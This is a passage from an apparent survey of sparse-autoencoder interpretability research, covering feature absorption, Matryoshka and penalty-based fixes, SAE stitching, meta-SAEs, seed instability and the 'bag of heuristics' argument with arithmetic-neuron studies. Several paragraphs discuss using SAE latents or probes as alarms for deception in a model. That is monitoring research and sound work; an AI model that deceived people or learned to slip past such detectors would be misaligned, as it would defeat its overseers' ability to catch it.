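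To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The measure is

absorption rate = absorbed words / words starting with the letter that the probe identifies

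This measure is conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakened. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that attention has moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers. Chanin and colleagues still found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents.

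The cause is a hierarchy among features. The word "short" always starts with S, so whenever the network represents "short", it can also represent "starts with S". Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The two latents compute

general latent: ReLU((s − δw)·x), with direction s

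specific latent: ReLU(w·x), with direction w + δs

For "short", x = s + w. The general latent is 1 − δ and the specific latent is 1, so the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly:

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

The two coefficients add up to 2 − δ, so training can reduce the sparsity penalty by increasing δ. At δ = 1, the general latent is inactive on "short" but still activates on other words with S. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the specific latent's direction grows longer as δ increases. If we hold its length at 1, the coefficients add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

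Unlike the deception example, absorption requires no spare latent, only a hierarchy or something close to one. If "short" could appear without "starts with S", the specific latent would wrongly add some of s. In a small simulation by Chanin and colleagues with four features and four latents, the SAE recovered all the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature occurred only together with another. When the two occurred together 95 percent of the time, the absorption was partial, and the general latent's value fell from 1 to 0.67 when the specific feature was present.

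These results are strong evidence that a latent can look reliable without being so, but they don't show that a reliable latent has to be atomic. In the simulation with full absorption, the general latent's direction matched the true feature perfectly, and only its encoder missed cases. Conversely, a composite latent that responds to all blue squares and nothing else detects blue squares reliably. Chanin and colleagues don't consider all splitting harmful. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capitals and one for lowercase letters, and both were easy to identify and use together.

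A safety team could also use a probe instead of a latent. In the deception example, a probe along d gives 1 for cheating in an exam, since (d + e)·d = 1. But researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they can only look for properties they have already thought of. A probe can also detect something that the network doesn't yet represent. Olah describes image classifiers with detectors for dog snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before the dog-head detector. A probe on that layer can combine these to predict dog heads accurately, although the layer may have no dog-head feature. This doesn't matter much for an alarm, but it could mislead someone trying to explain the network.

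Researchers have also changed how they train SAEs. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nested several dictionaries, so that each larger one contains the smaller ones. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, then from the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later, the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" latent, so it reconstructs the activation for "short" better if the "starts with S" latent is active.

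They compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard SAE that fixes the average number of active latents. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter and BatchTopK needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

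According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the nested design of Matryoshka SAEs also worsens a different problem, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together. The smallest nested dictionaries are especially prone to this. Weighting the dictionaries differently in the loss improved several scores, but the trade-off shows that a change that makes latents more reliable can also make them less atomic.

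Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, tried to reduce absorption without this nesting. They added a penalty for latents with similar directions, based on how active each latent is over a whole batch of examples. Suppose a batch has 100 words that start with S, one of which is "short", and each feature has a strength of 1. Without absorption, the general latent is active on all 100 words and the specific latent on one. With full absorption, the general latent is active on the other 99, and the specific latent has a coefficient of √2 on "short". The usual sparsity penalty adds up the coefficients:

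- without absorption: 100 + 1 = 101
- with absorption: 99 + √2 ≈ 100.4

The new penalty squares each latent's coefficients, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root, before adding the results for the two latents:

- without absorption: √100 + √1 = 11
- with absorption: √99 + √2 ≈ 11.4

The new penalty makes absorption less likely, whereas the usual one makes it more likely. The full method also multiplies the new penalty by a measure of the two directions' similarity, so the penalty has little effect on unrelated latents.

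On Gemma-2-2B, this SAE had less absorption than BatchTopK and reconstructed the activations about as well. In the main comparison, Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption but worse reconstruction. The proof that the new penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 pairs of latents Jin and colleagues checked. They warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features with similar directions. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting the patterns of words that occur together in the training text also reduced absorption.

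Absorption is therefore not inevitable in SAEs. But the absorption rates for Matryoshka SAEs and for Jin and colleagues' method come from tests on first letters, where researchers can easily check every answer. A low rate on these tests doesn't guarantee that a latent for deception will activate on every instance of deception.

A safety team using a latent to detect deception would need to test it on many kinds of deception, including cheating in exams, but would not need to establish that it is atomic. Deception might divide into saying something false and intending to mislead, and the network might use these two features separately. Even if it did, a latent that responded to every case of deception would still make a good alarm.

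## Whether current methods find atomic features

If an SAE had found a network's canonical units, a larger dictionary would add nothing new, no latent would break down into simpler ones, and a second training run would produce the same latents. Researchers have run these three checks on language models, most of them small, and current SAEs fail all three to some degree. The reasons they fail are less clear.

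### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues looked for missing features with a method they call *SAE stitching*. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Because an SAE's output is a sum, researchers can add the contribution of one latent from a large SAE to the output of a smaller one. If this brings the output closer to the real activation, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it moves the output further away, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and the stitched version counts it twice.

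Trying every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compared each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They called the latent *novel* if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. They chose this cutoff after adding latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, one at a time. Latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and more similar ones tended to increase it.

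They then converted small SAEs into larger ones. First they added the larger SAE's novel latents. Next they linked each reconstruction latent to every sufficiently similar latent in the smaller SAE, and replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each linked group with those from the larger one. They repeated this to go from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, which suggests that the larger SAEs described much of the same information more sparsely.

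The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and so were the next three sizes, because each increase in size added more novel latents.

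The cutoff of 0.7 is a rough guide. A blue-square latent made equally of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, to each of them, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. A latent for large blue squares, made equally of three perpendicular directions, has a similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, to each and would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. The drop in error is therefore better evidence of missing information than the number of novel latents. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to lower the cutoff to 0.4.

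### Taking Einstein apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a composite would. To see whether such latents break down, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It rewrites each direction d as a sum of a few *meta-latents*:

d ≈ a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + a₃m₃ + …

A meta-SAE trained on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland and words that start with R, and the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The link to Californian cities looks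 more like an association in the training text than a part of what "Android" means.

To check the labels, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the right latent from five. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The labels therefore carry information about the latents, but they may describe a latent's associations rather than its parts, since a person can often identify a thing as easily from either.

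The meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variance in the directions. For a rough comparison, suppose its dictionary were 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions. The best match for an unrelated direction would have a squared cosine of at most about 2 ln(2304)/768, or 0.02, so the four best matches would explain around 8 percent of the variance. A trained dictionary would do better than a random one, but 55 percent still suggests a good deal of shared structure. The other 45 percent could contain further parts, or something specific to Einstein that has no simpler parts.

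Latents can share structure whether or not they are composites. If each latent were a sum of "the" and a topic, a meta-SAE could save space by representing their common direction with one meta-latent. It could do the same if the network has hundreds of distinct features for "the", as Bricken and colleagues conjectured. To distinguish these cases, we need to know whether the network itself responds to the parts separately.

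An informal experiment on GPT-2 small, by the researchers who introduced meta-SAEs, offers some evidence that later layers can respond to part of a latent's direction without the rest. Replacing the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris changed the model's preferred answers for Tokyo's country, continent, language and currency to those for Paris. The researchers then rebuilt the Tokyo direction without three of its meta-latents and with one from Paris. This changed the language to French and the currency to the euro but left the country and continent the same. However, they tried this on only a few cities, and they found the successful edits by searching through all the combinations of meta-latents. Some combinations of attributes could not be changed separately, and one edit that moved Tokyo to France used a meta-latent for words ending in "-us".

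Meta-latents are probably not atomic either. The meta-SAE is also trained to use few units at a time, which again favors combining parts that occur together. Its results also depend on its size, because a meta-SAE with as many meta-latents as there are latents could copy them. Leask and colleagues found that the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Doubts about whether a small SAE finds atoms therefore apply to a meta-SAE too.

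A small meta-SAE also misses rare concepts. For example, the physics part of the Einstein latent's decomposition was mostly about electricity and energy, although Einstein is best known for relativity. The experiment shows that many latents can be approximated by more general ones, but a more general latent isn't necessarily simpler. "Scientist" covers more people than "Einstein", yet the network might build "scientist" out of features for laboratories, universities and research.

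### Changing the random seed

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs recovered a unique set of features, the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

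Since an SAE's latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, and the figure was 30 percent for SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents each. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

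Latents without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the other SAE might never have found the first latent.

Other experiments found much more agreement. Leask and colleagues reported that 94 percent of latents in GPT-2 SAEs of the same size had a counterpart with a decoder similarity above 0.7. Their test was easier because it ignored the encoders, but the type of SAE also matters. They used a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with a penalty on GPT-2, these agreed more than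 TopK SAEs did. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew or more latents were active, and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, varying only the starting weights between SAEs. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52 percent of the latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent.

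Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Longer training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

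Stable latents seem to reflect something the network has learned. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated explanations could still score well. But stability is not evidence that a latent is atomic. If sparsity favours latents for the nine coloured shapes, it pushes the SAE towards the same nine composites whatever the seed. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81 percent of the latents in an SAE with a sparsity penalty were stable and almost none were unstable. However, that SAE explained 83 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents.

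Individual unstable latents pointed in different directions from seed to seed, but together they occupied similar regions of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often find the same region and divide it along different axes. But by their measure, the unstable directions fill about 60 percent of the 768 available dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of a typical direction, so some overlap between seeds is expected.

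Their synthetic experiment is cleaner because the true features are known. They invented 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. The first 80 pointed in general directions, and the last 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The directions the SAEs learned for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true features poorly. This matters for interpreting the results on language models, because the 20 features did exist, but the SAEs found only the plane they lay in and not the correct directions within it.

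Instability could also arise where no particular directions are the right ones. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts vary continuously along curves or surfaces, as hue does around a colour wheel. If a network represents hue as a point on a circle, and all hues are equally common, an SAE can represent every point with three latents whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at most two of which are active at once. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that works equally well. Each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest original ones, a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the usual cutoff, the two SAEs share no latents, even though they describe the same circle.

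Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often mix two ways of representing such shapes. A few latents can span the whole space that contains the shape, as in the example, or many latents can each cover a small stretch of it. They recommend looking for groups of latents that together describe one shape. Their explanation fits the weekday circle well, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the unstable latents, many of which respond to word fragments, which don't obviously lie on a smooth curve.

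### Training and scoring for atomicity

If ordinary training favours composites, a different training objective might favour atoms. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together and penalised the first whenever the second could reconstruct its directions. For a latent with direction d and reconstruction d̂, the penalty is

p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

The penalty is close to 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs the direction easily and close to 0 when it fails. σ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction error grows. Training alternates between the SAE, which moves its directions away from what the meta-SAE can reconstruct, and the meta-SAE, which adapts to the new directions.

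Levinson calls a latent atomic if it represents one coherent concept from a single region of the activation space. The experiments used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. Levinson assumed that atomic latents are more independent, so he measured atomicity by how strongly the activity of each pair of latents was correlated, positively or negatively. With the best settings, the average strength of these correlations was 7.5 percent lower than in an ordinary SAE. A language model also used a description of each latent to tell real examples from altered ones. Its average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent.

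These gains are small and less secure than they first appear. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs that Levinson trained averaged 0.00215. If the figures are comparable, the new SAE's value of about 0.00210 is only 2 percent below the average of those four. The description scores improved for only 51.6 percent of matched latents. At the highest penalty strength, the correlations were 2.6 to 3.8 percent above the ordinary SAE's, which conflicts with Levinson's claim that the effect grows steadily with the strength of the penalty. Results on Gemma 2 9B were mixed, and those SAEs were not fully trained.

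It is also unclear whether the latents in the examples of success are atomic. On Gemma, an ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies", while the new SAE had separate latents for cookies as food and cookies in web browsers, which makes each latent easier to describe. But if the network has one feature for the word "cookies" and another for text about food, "cookies in text about food" is a composite of the two, like "the" in physics, and the new SAE would be less atomic than the old one. The penalty does not rule this out, because a composite is hard to reconstruct if the meta-SAE has not learned its parts.

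Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed a set of tests instead of a training method. They want a dictionary to serve as a basis of "atomic interpretable units", which an explanation can refer to directly without dividing them further. They set five criteria:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
- The dictionary covers all the concepts.
- Each latent represents one concept.
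- Every latent is sometimes active.
- Few latents are active on any one input.

None of these tests whether a latent divides into simpler features. The dictionary of nine coloured shapes meets all five if we take the coloured shapes as the concepts. It reconstructs the activations perfectly, has no unused latents and needs only one active latent at a time. Its most similar latents, such as those for blue squares and blue circles, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, below Zhang and Wang's main redundancy cutoff of 0.7. In their framework, a unit is atomic because someone has decided to explain things in terms of it. This choice can be reasonable, but it is closer to the circuit standard than to the search for indivisible features.

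The results are still useful for judging latents. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, mainly on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and grouped latents by their average share of the total activation. A language model described each latent, and a language model then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the latent. The whole ranking was correct 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1 percent for the rest. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The difference between the groups is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE. The comparison also depends on a language model's judgement, and a latent with a large share may not have a large effect on the network's output.

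The median latent in the same quarter had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, or latents with similar decoder directions. Some of these may be one feature split among several latents that are active in different contexts. In an SAE trained on Pythia 160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations on prompts where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the score of the token "aim" by a similar amount, and their wider effects on the output were also similar.

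This experiment goes further than comparing directions because it tests how the network uses them. If two latents have the same effect wherever researchers insert them, the network may be using one feature that the SAE has split. The evidence here covers one pair of latents and a small set of prompts.

### Wrong tool, wrong size or no atoms

The wrong dictionary size is unlikely to fully explain these failures. In the stitching experiments, larger dictionaries gained features that smaller ones had missed, but they also gained composites, so a dictionary large enough to be complete may be too large to be atomic. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds, whereas we would expect more agreement if they were approaching a unique set of features. When Leask and colleagues tested how well single latents could classify text in eight datasets, the best dictionary size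 depended on the dataset.

Enlarging a dictionary may not make it complete. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divided the SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the second part stayed about the same as dictionaries became many times larger, with the number of active latents fixed. New SAEs trained on the second part had less interpretable latents than those trained on the first. The second part may therefore contain few of the simple directions that SAEs are trained to find, in which case adding latents would not remove it.

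Larger dictionaries can also make individual latents less reliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activate a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the latent was active on those. The average share of new texts that activated the latent fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE. In an SAE with a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with very clear meanings were active on at most half of the new texts. When a new text failed to activate a latent, people judged it indistinguishable from the originals 79 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for real examples. These failures could come from absorption or from latents that are narrower than their descriptions.

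The evidence is stronger that the SAE is the wrong tool, or at least has the wrong objective. SAEs fail to recover known features in artificial data when those features form hierarchies, occur together or share a plane. Since the method misses atoms that researchers built into the data, its failure on GPT-2 doesn't show that GPT-2 has no atoms. The share of stable latents also changes with the SAE's sparsity rule, even though the network stays the same. If some of a network's atoms are circles, like the one for weekdays, an SAE will return only pieces of them.

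Better tools might then find a unique set. Gerasimov and colleagues made some progress by pooling latents from many SAEs, removing duplicates and building a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After a little further training, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It is more reproducible, but its latents may still be composites that SAEs tend to learn whatever the seed. In their synthetic data, the researchers also recovered some of the 20 features in the shared plane by looking at cases where only one unstable latent was active, since other features in the plane were then less likely to obscure the one present.

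The results provide the least evidence on whether unique atoms exist. Rotating the three latents for hue shows that several dictionaries can be equally good, but they all describe the same circle, which could be a two-dimensional atom. The case against unique atoms would be stronger if researchers found two different sets of variables that both predicted how the network responds to edits, with no simpler set underlying both. Experiments that only compare dictionaries with one another can't show this. Researchers would have to change one proposed variable at a time inside the network, as in the experiments on Tokyo and on "the", for many more features than anyone has tested this way.

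## The argument that understandable circuits are enough

Researchers could ask whether they need atomic features before putting more work into finding them. One argument that they don't comes from *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an October 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI alignment researchers discuss their work. The author describes the post as theorising "on topics I'm not qualified for" and asks readers for ways to test the argument.

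### Heuristics instead of features

The post's basic unit is the *heuristic*, a local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. One heuristic might add 5 to the "dog" direction when the "dog ears" and "dog snout" features are both present. Another might look up the location of the Eiffel Tower and return "Paris". Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, a network copes with unfamiliar inputs by combining its heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. It might also plan or search, but it would do so through heuristics.

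The author argues that an explanation should tell us why a network did what it did, and that it does this if it is faithful, complete, minimal and comprehensible. An explanation is comprehensible if a person can understand each heuristic and how they all work together, probably with help from AI. Atomic variables are not among these requirements. If a heuristic takes "blue square" as its input and we know what a blue square is, we can follow that step without splitting the input into "blue" and "square". On this account, features matter only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics.

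The author doesn't expect a single correct explanation either. For the network that sorts pictures of eggs and cubes, the author would accept an explanation with variables for colour and shape or one with a variable for each kind of object. On this view, it is much less worrying that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, because two dictionaries could both lead to good explanations.

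The author suspects that researchers focus on features partly for historical reasons, since *Zoom In* called them the fundamental unit of neural networks. Training an SAE to catalogue every feature takes a lot of compute, and explaining one answer may not require a full catalogue. But the author concedes that looking for the most atomic features could be the best way to find heuristics.

### Three tests with a formula and one without

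The first three requirements come from Wang and colleagues, who defined them for the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. They run a circuit C on its own by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names. F(C) is how much higher the circuit then scores "Mary" than "John", averaged over many such sentences. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of parts K.

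- C is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- C is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of its parts.
- C is minimal if, for every part v, there is a set K of other parts for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

The test for completeness removes the same parts from the circuit and from the model, and checks that both get worse by the same amount. Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and D. Either A or B alone is enough for a score of 4, and D has nothing to do with the task. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since it scores 4 like the full model. If we remove A from both, the results differ:

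- circuit without A: F(∅) = 0
- model without A: F({B, D}) = 4

The circuit is incomplete because it leaves out B, and adding B fixes this. To check that the circuit of A and B is minimal, we have to remove B before testing A, because otherwise B takes over when A is removed and the score stays at 4. With B gone, removing A lowers the score from 4 to 0, so A is necessary, and the same reasoning applies to B. If we also add D, the circuit is no longer minimal, because removing D never changes the score.

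GPT-2 small has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. The full circuit includes these backup heads.

The full model's average score was 3.56, and the circuit's was within 0.46 of it, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the preference for "Mary". Completeness was harder to check, since even 26 parts have about 67 million subsets. Removing random sets of parts, or a whole class of heads, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But a search that chose parts one at a time to maximize the difference found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score, so the circuit fails the strictest version of the completeness test. Every part passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by only about 1 percent of its original value.

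A smaller circuit without the backup heads was within 0.1 of the model's score, making it more faithful than the full circuit, but it was easily shown to be incomplete by removing parts at random. Agreement with the model's output is therefore a poor guide to whether a circuit leaves something out. "Complete" also refers only to attention heads here, because the researchers left the MLP layers running. The model couldn't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

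There is no formula for comprehensibility, but one possible test is to ask someone who knows the explanation to predict what the model will do in a new situation. Wang and colleagues tried something close to this. Their circuit finds the right name, "Mary", by detecting that the other name, "John", appears twice, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding an extra "John" instead gave a rate of 0.4 percent. The explanation led to a correct prediction, though the researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without it.

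The lack of a formula matters because a whole network can pass the other three tests. The full model, treated as its own circuit, is perfectly faithful and complete, and it is also minimal if every part affects the behaviour in at least one of the comparisons. Without the fourth requirement, a complete list of the network's weights would count as an explanation.

### One answer, one task or the whole network

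How hard it is to satisfy the fourth requirement depends on how much of the network we want to explain. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* distinguishes three degrees of success.

A *weak victory* means being able to explain any single forward pass (one run of the network on one input). Researchers could discard everything except the heuristics and still closely reproduce the output. The author guesses that a forward pass might involve between 1,000 and 1,000,000 heuristics, and admits in a footnote to making up the figure. At one minute per heuristic, reading them all would take between 17 hours and almost two years of nonstop work, so the author expects to need AI for this.

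A *medium victory* covers a class of inputs that people would recognise as one task, such as all sentences like the one about John and Mary. The explanation has to hold for every variation of the task, whereas a list of heuristics for one forward pass doesn't have to cover other inputs. A *strong victory*, which the author says "seems hard", means knowing every heuristic in the network and how they combine.

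Composite variables cause the least trouble at the weak degree, since a variable for blue eggs is enough to explain one answer about a blue egg. To explain a whole task, we need a variable for every combination that can occur, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added property. An explanation of a whole network also has to cover any part that uses colour regardless of shape. A person would probably prefer to name "blue" than to list every blue thing, and would then have found one of the simpler features that the atomic-feature standard requires. The two standards therefore differ most for a single answer and may nearly agree for a whole network.

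The author also mentions a risk at the weak degree. Explaining a single forward pass may require understanding the whole family of tasks it belongs to, and then even the easiest kind of success would take a lot of work.

### How language models do arithmetic

The author's main evidence is a study of arithmetic, added to the post in November 2024. Arithmetic looks like a hard case for the hypothesis because children learn one procedure that works for any two numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) examined how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The study used only numbers that the models read as single tokens, so the results might not apply to models that read numbers digit by digit.

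To find the circuit in Llama3-8B, they replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. The researchers measured faithfulness as a proportion:

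faithfulness = (N(C) − N(∅)) / (N(M) − N(∅))

N is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, and ∅ is the model with all components ablated. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations, but this doesn't mean it gets 96 percent of the answers right. Suppose N(∅) is 0.4 and N(M) is 1. If the circuit gives the right answer a score of 19.5 and a wrong answer the highest score, 20, then N(C) is 0.975 and the faithfulness is 0.96, even though the circuit's answer is wrong.

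About 200 neurons per MLP layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep faithfulness high for each operation. Many respond to patterns a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to results divisible by 8 or to a particular digit in a particular place. Still others respond when a number is subtracted from itself, and raise the score of "0".

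Several neurons can together determine an answer that none of them determines alone. Suppose a model is computing 226 − 68. One neuron adds 1 to the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third adds 1 to the scores of numbers with 5 as the tens digit. Only the correct answer, 158, gets all three points.

Nikankin and colleagues labeled the neurons with an algorithm that compares the prompts that fit a pattern with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron is most active. For neurons that directly promote answers, the algorithm also considers how much they raise the right answer's score. If the two lists overlap by more than 60 percent, the neuron gets the label. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 percent received at least one label. This cutoff is lenient for broad patterns. Half of all prompts begin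 with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would still overlap with that pattern by about 50 percent. A match with a narrow range of results is much more informative.

Two ablation experiments tested the labels. In the first, the researchers set all the neurons for one type of heuristic to zero. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other prompts. Many answers stayed correct because several types of heuristic support each one, and because some neurons miss cases that fit their labels. In the second experiment, the researchers ablated neurons from the heuristics that should apply to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to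 zero, even early in training.

These experiments are good evidence that the labels pick out neurons the model relies on for a particular calculation. The researchers ran them without first establishing whether "result between 150 and 180" is atomic, which also helps the post's argument. The study is weaker evidence that a person can follow the whole calculation. The researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the wrong ones, and the neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on those prompts, so someone who knew every label would still have trouble predicting the model's mistakes.

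The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognise, and most of the neurons without a label had no clear pattern. The post's author similarly argues that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so interpretability researchers will find more evidence for them whether or not they account for most of a network's behaviour.

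In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether models use the same neurons when the format of a problem changes. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A compact set of neurons in the later layers was important in all three formats, and these neurons belonged to the same families of heuristics in each. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the answers, including more than 97 percent for addition and subtraction. The copied activations came from a run that had already found the answer, so the experiment is better evidence of how these neurons pass on an answer than of what went wrong in the failed run. It still extends the account to a wider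 class of inputs, as a medium victory requires.

Nikankin and colleagues think it unlikely that the models also have a separate algorithm for arithmetic. However, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) explains addition in two of the same models with a single algorithm.

### Logic gates and computers

The post concedes that anything can be broken down into a large enough bag of heuristics, so the hypothesis fits any network. It defends the hypothesis on the grounds that the claim most relevant to interpretability, that people will be able to understand the heuristics, could still turn out to be false.

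A commenter replied that this claim doesn't follow from the hypothesis. A single logic gate is easy to understand. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. But a computer has a vast number of gates, and nobody can understand what it is doing by going through them one by one. The commenter thought the author had simply added a hypothesis about interpretability to one about heuristics.

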